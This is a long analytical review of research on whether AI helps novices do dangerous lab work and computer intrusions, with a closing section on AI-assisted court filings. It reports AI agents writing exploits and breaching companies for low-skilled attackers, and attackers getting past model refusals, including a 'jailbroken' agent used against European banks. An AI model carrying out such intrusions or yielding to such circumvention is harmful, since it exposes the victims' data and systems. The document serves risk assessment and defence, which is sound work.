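Active Site explains the low numbers by the need to succeed at every core task, which multiplies the chances together. This explanation is incomplete because success at one task was linked to success at another. If producing the virus and assembling the DNA had been unrelated, only 2% or 3% of participants would have managed both, but 5% to 7% did. The finishers were probably a few capable people who did well at everything, and the main result depended heavily on how many of them were randomly assigned to each group. In the control group, people who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning also succeeded more often at growing cells.

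### The pooled estimate

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks. It estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, so that tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. It also allows for some people being better than others at every task.

For a typical task of this kind, the statistical model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that ratio, if 12% of people would complete a task without AI, about 17% would complete it with AI. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The estimated ratio for completing the core tasks is 1.32, even though fewer people in the AI group completed them, because the model also takes into account the group's better results on other tasks.

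The estimate is a reasonable summary, but it rests on more assumptions than the main result. Hong and colleagues chose the statistical model after the trial, though they used a standard method to find the one that best predicted the data, and other versions gave broadly similar overall estimates. The pooling also assumes that the effects are similar across tasks. The conversations with the AI models give some reason to doubt this, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got wrong answers about assembling DNA.

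### Progress short of success

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The only exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, apparently from a different division of the tasks.)

This is weaker evidence than it seems because the 22 steps are not independent. If they were separate coin tosses, chance would produce a score of 21 or better about five times in a million. But anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, and the same people attempted every task, so a small early lead can show up repeatedly. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. On the single intermediate goal that the researchers had registered for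 each task, the AI group was ahead on every task except producing the virus.

Much of the early advantage probably came from getting started sooner. A novice has to find out what methods exist and what they require before starting, and a chatbot can explain that in a minute. In the DNA task, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group did, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

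Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This comparison slightly disfavors AI as a whole, because people with AI had several models to choose from. They also used AI models more often than any single website. Still, a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

Between the second week and the eighth, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

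Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. Those who used them more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells. This is weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, and the estimate doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1, which is older than most of the models in the Active Site trial.

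On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, and one of the five without it did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The researchers report that three of the five without AI had also succeeded by then, but their account of the second attempts brings that total to only two. They say that the results are consistent with AI helping, but that the trial was too small to establish that it did.

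An expert also stepped in when participants got stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what the same people could have done alone.

The pilot is more useful for its observations of how volunteers used the models. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech as well as text, but found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. The model also kept referring to a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 with its research mode seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that the answers were too long and that reading them slowed the work.

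The researchers concluded that their procedure was too easy to reveal much, since most people could finish it with some help. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because its tasks were too hard for most novices to finish. An experiment is unlikely to detect a benefit from AI when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails, and nobody knew beforehand how well novices would do. The Los Alamos team recommends recording in detail where people get stuck and how the AI system helps or misleads them, rather than aiming mainly for statistical significance.

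### Missing skill or wrong advice

The trial's main result is compatible with participants having failed either because they lacked hands-on practice or because the models gave them wrong advice. Newer, better models would change little in the first case but could remove much of the problem in the second.

People who study biological weapons have long disagreed about how much protection tacit knowledge provides. Revill and Jefferson argue that debates about weapons programmes often neglect it, but also that information technology has worn away parts of it. The tacit knowledge explanation is that a written procedure leaves out much of what its writer knows, so an inexperienced reader fails for reasons the text doesn't mention. The high ratings for YouTube fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that keeping samples free of contamination and judging the health of cells by eye may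 be easier to learn from a demonstration than from a written answer.

The results also count against the simplest version of the argument that laboratory skills must be learned in person. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group taught themselves to do it. The success rate was far lower for assembling DNA, which involved a good deal of planning on a computer before any bench work.

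In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND examined that task more closely by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one planning step, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable way to combine them. A model can in principle do this from the information provided, without any laboratory skill.

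By the trial's original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 completed the task. On that count, the other 44 appeared to have had a good plan but failed at the lab work.

However, many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

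| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with an unsuitable method | 4 |
| Had a workable choice but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people, 29 had a workable choice, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to 41%.

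The trial found no benefit from AI on this task, but it would have found a clear one if all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded. The AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate of 32%, compared with 18% in the control group.

This is close to the best case, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper figure. People who plan well may also be better at bench work, so the 31 who planned badly might have failed there more often than the other 29, even with the right materials. The notebooks also record a sequence of attempts, so someone who made a workable choice, spoiled it through poor technique and then switched to a wrong one would appear in the table as a planning failure. Among the 29 with a workable choice, more than half still failed. The reanalysis shows that wrong choices were a major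 obstacle, but lack of skill may also have been one.

The 29 also come only from the AI group. By the original, looser count, the control group requested correct materials about as often. Using AI instead of a search engine therefore doesn't seem to have made people's planning worse, but it didn't improve it either, even though one might have expected AI to help most at this step.

Wrong advice and inexperience are also hard to separate completely. A trained biologist given the same advice would often have noticed the mistake or known what else to ask. The novices followed it because they did not know enough to doubt it, much as the office workers using an agent accepted a circular analysis. A model that makes fewer mistakes reduces the need for such judgment, so the barrier could fall without the user learning anything.

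### How long laboratory skills take to learn

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), another SecureBio article, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills too different to form one barrier. Some of it is expert judgment that people could write down but usually don't, some is muscle memory, and some exists only in the habits of a team. Jia and colleagues think the more important questions are how long each skill takes to acquire and whether a harmful project would need it at all.

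By one estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that no manual describes, can take years. The same source argues that the simplest routes to misuse need mostly the basic skills, so inexperience protects against misuse less than many people assume.

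As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the approximately 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the about 7,500 students who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year. Most of these students had teachers, though, and someone else had usually chosen a project that could work. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. After eight weeks, most people in both groups could measure liquids accurately and grow cells, which supports the estimate for basic techniques. The trial gives no comparable support for the claim that these skills are nearly sufficient, since most of the same people failed at the later tasks.

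If Jia and colleagues are right, the case for large uplift from AI also has to change. Novices who can learn manual techniques from videos in a few weeks don't need a chatbot to teach them those techniques. AI would mainly help with planning and troubleshooting, which otherwise take years to learn.

### What newer models do better

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and recommend the right materials and method on the planning step. The newer models also handle poorly worded questions much better, which may matter as much as the gain in accuracy because novices often leave out relevant information or use the wrong term. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

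Their comparison tests newer models on problems from the trial, without new participants, so it measures the quality of the advice but not what people would do with it. In the Oxford trial, users often failed to reach a correct decision even when the chatbot had made a correct suggestion. Laboratory work adds another stage at which things can go wrong.

Other tests also suggest that models have improved on hard problems. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate question difficulty and model ability together. They found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks.

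Models still have difficulty choosing what to do next in a real project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, an agent received all the information the laboratory had at a certain point and had to decide on the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

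The criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The work is also more advanced than that in the Active Site trial, and the test comes from a start-up looking for partners in this field. The results are still relevant to novices, because the agent often showed that it had the necessary knowledge only after a one-sentence hint. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking, but a novice whose experiment has failed is unlikely to know what hint to give.

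*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a new benchmark for the kind of planning that so many participants failed at, tests models on a single reply to a fixed request. The paper notes that scientists usually go back and forth with a model, and that a simulator cannot capture everything that varies at the bench. A good score would support the finding that models now plan better, but it would not show that more experiments succeed.

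Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar contrast among professional scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These scientists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so missing skill can't be the whole reason that AI helps less in the laboratory.

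### Robots in place of hands

Laboratory robots could make the user's manual skill matter less. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote the program for a robot to carry out one routine kind of DNA assembly. The experiment worked in all three runs. The first drafts of the programs contained errors, mostly wrong equipment names, but the model corrected them in one round after seeing the error message. The real runs went better than the simulated ones, apparently because researchers kept returning error messages until the program ran, while in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work.

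Three successes with one routine procedure are a small sample, and the people running the robot were not novices. A larger system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, called AutoDNA, uses AI agents to turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, explains that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The person making the request may need little expertise, but only because the people who set up and run the laboratory have supplied it.

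Turner concludes that automated laboratories can reduce the practical knowledge their users need, which would widen access to useful research but also lower barriers to dangerous work. He adds that the AutoDNA study does not show that novices can do dangerous work with AutoDNA, or measure how much it would help them. For now, users need access to an expensive automated laboratory, whose staff could notice what they are asking for.

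### The missing repeat

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2026. The best evidence about novices doing laboratory work therefore concerns models more than a year old, and the tests that provide the best evidence about current models did not include novices. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, and suggests extending the method to doctoral students and specialised biology software.

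Righetti argues in his post for METR that the first trial will make later ones easier to interpret because it settled how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. His example of a result that would matter for policy is a gain of 15 percentage points. A repeat trial of the same size would probably detect such a gain, but it would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same kind of test.

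## Low-skilled people attempting computer intrusions

An AI agent can in principle carry out an entire computer intrusion, because every step, from finding a weak point to copying the data, consists of commands and code sent over a network. In the laboratory trials, by contrast, users had to do part of the work by hand, and even an automated laboratory needs people to stock and repair it.

Computer intrusion is also dual-use. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems and report the flaws. The testers do much the same things as criminals, but with the owner's permission. They train on practice systems, and researchers can use similar systems to watch novices attempt an intrusion without anyone breaking the law.

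### Novices with chatbots

In RAND's security trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, 157 people took part in *capture-the-flag* challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving a hidden piece of text as proof. Half of the participants could use AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the three main challenges was a chain of steps that made up a complete attack.

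AI made no statistically significant difference to most outcomes, for novices or for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants.

The trial was too small to show that novices gained more from AI than technical participants did. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, which gives their 18-point gain a margin of error of about 20 points. The margin for the difference between the two groups' gains would be about 30 points. RAND calls the result limited evidence of greater uplift among novices.

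AI helped novices most with the first questions in each challenge. RAND calls this an "onboarding" effect, in which AI gave people some of the basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, without making them much better at the later steps.

Help with the first step of an attack adds little to the chance of completing it when the later steps are hard. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of passing the first and a 30% chance of passing each of the others. The chance of completing the attack is about 1.4%. If AI raises only the chance of passing the first step, to 80%, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 2.2%. A trial of 157 people would almost certainly miss that gain. RAND therefore recommends that researchers measure the bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. It also warns companies to expect more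 persistent attackers.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. These differences were not significant either. They also cover only the people who finished, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. If AI helped some slow participants finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on, the figures understate the time it saved.

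Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. RAND concludes that the refusals made participants less efficient. It is harder to know whether the refusals stopped anyone from finishing, because people who got further probably also asked for more sensitive help.

### The same challenges given to an agent

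In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a re-test of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every challenge for less than $20 in total.

| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the steps | 157 people, half of them with AI | An agent under light supervision |
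| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours for the harder challenges | Less than an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |
| Active defenders | None | None |

The models had improved, and an agent was now carrying out the steps. With a chatbot, a novice has to run each suggested command, recognise which part of the output matters, describe it to the model and decide what to try next. The Oxford trial of medical advice showed how much information can get lost in such exchanges. An agent reads the output itself and tries again, so the user has fewer chances to leave something out or give up.

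The re-test can't separate the effects of these two changes. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* offers some evidence about agents. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps to attack and the other seven. Performance improved by about the same amount each time the computing available for an attempt was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. A user can therefore get further by paying for more computing, which takes money and patience but no extra skill.

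Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise can now solve these challenges in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. They didn't test this with new participants, but the inference is stronger than it would be for medical advice, because a patient has to describe their symptoms to a chatbot, whereas an agent can examine the target system directly. A novice could also have written the instructions the agent received.

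Still, the researchers who ran the trial gave those instructions themselves. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could tell when the agent had found it. In at least one run, a model also got a head start from progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents may exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

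A more important limitation is that nobody was defending the systems. A real company may have staff and software that notice unusual activity, lock accounts and repair flaws during an attack. Defenders can also use AI to do this. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want tests with active defenders, though these cost much more to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

The re-test is more alarming for unmonitored systems. Security professionals use the term *script kiddie* for someone who attacks systems with other people's programs. Such attackers used to need ready-made code even to exploit a publicly known flaw, but an AI agent can now write it on demand. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The re-test needed only publicly available models,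 not Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview, which then had restricted access.

### Attackers who left their records behind

Some real attackers have worked much as the re-test suggests. One copied Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to the security researchers OALABS. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the folder contained records of more than 1,000 agent sessions, in which the attacker broke into at least 14 companies.

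His instructions were often only a few vague words. Claude then looked for weak points, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected the data. OALABS concluded that he did not need to be an expert, because Claude did much of the planning and technical work that he seemed unable to do himself.

He also hid his identity poorly. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to it. The records contain no evidence that he made money from the break-ins. The agents refused most often when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, though he eventually got a list of suggestions.

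Safeguards otherwise did little to stop him. Claude recorded nine policy violations across the sessions and Codex recorded one, and he got past most of them. The researchers doubt that broader refusals are the solution. Thousands of security professionals make similar requests for legitimate work, and a model can't easily verify who has permission. Refusing all such requests would hurt defenders, while attackers could switch to older or less restrictive models.

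The attacker was probably not a complete novice. His folder contained several other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests that he regularly took over other people's agents, and he was running his own agent on someone else's server. He must have had some skill, or some other source of access, before the agents did the remaining work.

A similar case came to light in November 2026, again because the attacker left his records exposed. The security company SOCRadar found his server open to the internet, with 10 gigabytes of stolen data on it, and named the campaign BabidiGhost. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* reports SOCRadar's finding that a French-speaking man with almost no technical skill used an agent to attack more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days.

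He gave the agent 1,801 orders in plain, misspelled French, about 200 a day. The agent wrote the attack programs and sent 5,779 requests to its underlying model, roughly three for each order. Although the agent did the technical work, he directed it constantly rather than setting a goal and leaving it to run. The figure of 50 counts the organisations he attacked, and he may have got into far fewer.

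### The accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies see many more attackers than the few who expose their own records. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched the account holders' actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

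The similar counts for the least and most skilled attackers could mean that AI lets unskilled people attempt nearly everything that experts attempt, but they are weak evidence that the two groups were equally effective. An attacker can use a technique without succeeding, and Anthropic itself argues that the number of techniques is a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve. A suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to infiltrate organisations around the world employed 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of much less dangerous attackers whom Anthropic rated as a medium risk.

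*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the same data in more detail. It scores each account from 0 to 100 for risk, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in the rest of the score.

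Part of the reason may be that skill is difficult to judge from these records. If Claude wrote the code, an investigator has to infer the person's skill from their instructions, and a lazy expert may write much the same instructions as a novice. Such misjudgments would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a great deal.

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say improved detection may explain some of the increase. They also saw more attackers with low or moderate skill using Claude during live operations, whereas earlier ones had mostly used it to prepare. Most of the activity still came before that stage. About two-thirds of the 832 account holders used Claude to write malicious software, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. The typical account used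 16 techniques in each half of the year.

### What these records leave out

All of these records come from attackers who got caught or exposed themselves, and carelessness made that more likely. OALABS and SOCRadar could study their subjects only because both subjects had left everything in the open. A skilled attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware and cleans up afterwards would not appear in cases like these or among Anthropic's bans. The records therefore probably make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

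Published reports may also make unskilled attackers look more successful than they are. Suppose 1,000 novices try to break into companies with an AI agent, 5 succeed, and researchers happen to find the records of 2 of those 5. The public reads about two break-ins, just as it would if only 10 novices had tried and 5 had succeeded. The success rate is 0.5% in the first case and 50% in the second, but readers can't tell from the published reports which is true.

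Anthropic's 832 accounts don't fix this problem, because they include only the banned accounts for which the company had enough detail to identify techniques. Someone who asked two clumsy questions and gave up would leave little to analyse, so the average of 16 techniques probably overstates how many a typical unskilled attacker attempts.

There is no control group either. Some of these attackers might have broken into companies anyway, with programs written by other people. OALABS has strong evidence that the agent did most of the work, but the records of the man's sessions can't show what he would have achieved without it.

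### Incidents since the summer of 2026

A case in Seoul allows a rough comparison of one attacker before and after he adopted AI. In October 2026, police announced that they had broken up a group of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and private schools. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the campaign began in September 2025, when the 32-year-old alleged ringleader used an ordinary program to scan websites for flaws. At the end of August 2026, he began using an AI coding agent and Artex, an automated system for carrying out practice attacks. Police say he broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days.

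That leaves about 30 organisations for the preceding year, so his rate rose roughly sixteenfold, from about one break-in every 12 days to more than one a day. Police said that attacks on this scale used to require a whole hacking organisation. AI may not explain the entire increase, because he could also have been working longer hours or choosing easier targets, but it is hard to attribute a change this large to extra effort alone. No court has yet tested the police allegations.

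He is a poor example of a novice because he worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, where his job was to carry out mock attacks. He had studied arts and sports and told investigators that he learned from YouTube and blogs, but The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he learned to hack at the security company. The case is better evidence that AI greatly increases what one trained person can do than that it turns amateurs into hackers.

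Artex also featured in a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions that came to light at the end of September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven institutions lost the personal data of at least 68,000 people. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now makes hacking easy "even without specialized skills". That may be true, but it doesn't establish that the attacker lacked such skills.

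The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to someone who seemed to speak Chinese and to be motivated by money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists the models that CrowdStrike found the attacker had used with Artex: DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, each in a separate Claude Code session. If one developer bans an attacker who works this way, the other developers' models may still be available.

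AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the developer of Artex responded by ending updates and withdrawing its source code from the public. The developer did this by 9 October, but police say that the Seoul group continued until 13 October. Withdrawing a tool prevents new downloads, but does not necessarily stop people who already have a copy from using it.

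Other incidents attracted attention because of the attacker's age or the low cost. In July, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) covered a Japanese teenager accused of using ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks, an animation company. Some teenagers were skilled at breaking into computers long before chatbots, so his age is weak evidence that he was a novice. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50 in total. The low cost does not show how much skill the attacks required.

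Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) draws the strongest conclusions. It states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and describes individuals and small groups running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one, a lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties and media, took over at least four websites and extracted about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In another, a group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations and searched for unknown flaws in security products.

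These cases support the claim that fewer people can now do more, but they are weaker evidence about what unskilled people can do. The activist had a custom scanning program and, with Claude's help, carried out an attack using a previously undocumented flaw. The undergraduates were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable cases, which are not typical of misuse. It defines uplift as how much more harm is done with AI than without it, but it could observe only the harm done with AI.

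### Whether novices or experts gain more

Novices may have gained more from AI than technical people did in RAND's study, and a controlled study of *reverse engineering* found the same. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, which both attackers and defenders need to do. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues) recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. Each participant studied two programs of similar difficulty, with AI help on one chosen at random. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

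Participants had to explain in writing how someone could get a secret out of each program. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8. Participants' rate of understanding was their score divided by the minutes spent. With AI, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of about 98% before rounding. The experts' rate didn't change significantly.

With AI, the novices' rate also did not differ significantly from the experts'. Basque and colleagues describe this as reaching expert level, but with only 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a substantial gap. The novices averaged two years' experience, and the researchers mostly recruited people who had already used AI for this kind of work. Someone who had never looked at a program's code might not have known how to use the same help.

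The experts may have gained so little because the models helped mainly with standard components, many of which experts already recognise. The models correctly named these components, such as well-known encryption methods, 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people, but they were no better than people on the rest of the code. A novice may spend half an hour on a standard component before realising that it is routine. Experts also sometimes lost time because the AI reported security flaws that did not exist.

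A large contest seems to suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, which runs a platform for practising security skills, held a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) reports that the analysis covered 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI increased the output of elite teams by up to 4.1 times, compared with up to 1.4 times across all participants. The weakest teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because their agents got stuck in loops that nobody interrupted.

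However, another result from the contest suggests that AI helps less skilled teams more. Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7. AI apparently helped elite teams mainly by making them faster, and did more to help ordinary teams solve challenges they would otherwise have missed. On medium-difficulty challenges, the advantage from AI was greatest for mid-level teams.

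Neither pattern is strong evidence of AI's effect. Teams chose whether to enter with agents, and those able to set one up may have been better to begin with. Teams were also ranked by their results, so a team that used AI badly would rank near the bottom and count as evidence that AI doesn't help weak teams. Hack The Box sells training, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies still need skilled people.

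Records from criminals further support the idea that experts benefit most. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. It concluded that existing skill largely determines what a person can do with AI. Unskilled attackers could make malicious programs that worked, but the programs had limited functions and the attackers struggled to improve them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that novices struggled to get beyond creating the tools for an attack. The most skilled attackers produced tools that Talos called astonishing, including systems for finding a steady supply of unknown flaws.

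One man with little understanding of programming had an AI model build a program for flooding websites with traffic. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions that could send the traffic. When the program failed, he couldn't repair it himself, and the model increasingly objected to helping. The model had already delivered the basic version by then, but its refusals made the program harder to improve.

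Another operator knew a great deal about sending bulk email and little about software. He left nearly all the programming to AI and often told it only what result he wanted. The system broke constantly, and much of the AI's work was fixing problems its earlier changes had caused. But he knew enough about email to notice implausible figures, such as a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived. In the trials of office work, by contrast, people without data science training tended to accept results that looked too good.

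Task difficulty helps reconcile the different results. Experts succeed at easy challenges without AI, so only novices have room to improve. On very hard challenges, novices may fail with or without AI, as they did in RAND's trial. On open-ended work, such as searching for unknown flaws, experts can keep finding uses for a better tool. Basque and colleagues measured how fast people understood a small program, whereas Talos looked at what attackers managed to build, so it isn't surprising that the first found larger gains for novices and the second for experts.

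Agents let novices manage harder tasks, as the re-test showed when an agent solved challenges that had defeated nearly everyone. How much this matters outside a contest depends on whether an attacker needs to break into a particular system or will settle for any. Talos describes a French-speaking attacker, whom it rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, who used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated attack. His code was poor, with mislabelled flaws and features that didn't work. According to Axios, he scanned 9,180 systems and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them, or about one in 170. Because he had no particular target, he could benefit from a success rate that would be useless against a chosen system with a competent security team.

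## Courts and research archives receiving more AI-assisted submissions

AI can strain an institution even when everyone uses it lawfully. Judges have to deal with every lawsuit people file, and research archive staff have to look at each paper before posting it. The time and training needed to write these documents used to limit how many arrived.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

In the United States, people can bring a civil case in federal court without a lawyer, which is known as filing *pro se*. For about two decades, roughly 11% of federal civil cases had a self-represented party, leaving out cases brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. They also ran 200 complaints from each calendar year since 2019 through a program that detects AI-written text. (A complaint is the document that starts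 a lawsuit.)

| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year on average | About 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

In early 2026, the detector found AI text in 18% of complaints. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 self-represented cases filed in 2026 as of May.

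Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was much stronger in areas where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, than in areas such as patents. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not have hired a lawyer.

Self-represented cases take about as long to resolve as they used to, but they involve more paperwork. By mid-2025, they averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Each entry records a document or event, such as a motion or an order, so the count doesn't measure the number of pages. Because there were also more of these cases, the total number of these entries per court rose by 158%. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5.

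### Whether AI caused the increase

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no control group. Researchers have to infer AI's effect from when submissions increased and how they are written.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the published test of Shah and Levy's detector did not include legal writing, and that such tools wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. However, the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests that false alarms are rare in complaints. The detector may still miss a lot of AI use, especially when people rewrite the text. The sample also includes complaints written by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many self-represented people used AI.

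*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints, all by self-represented people, in civil rights and one other large category. It scored each complaint on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the relevant figure is the increase in the share of high-scoring complaints since then. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms.

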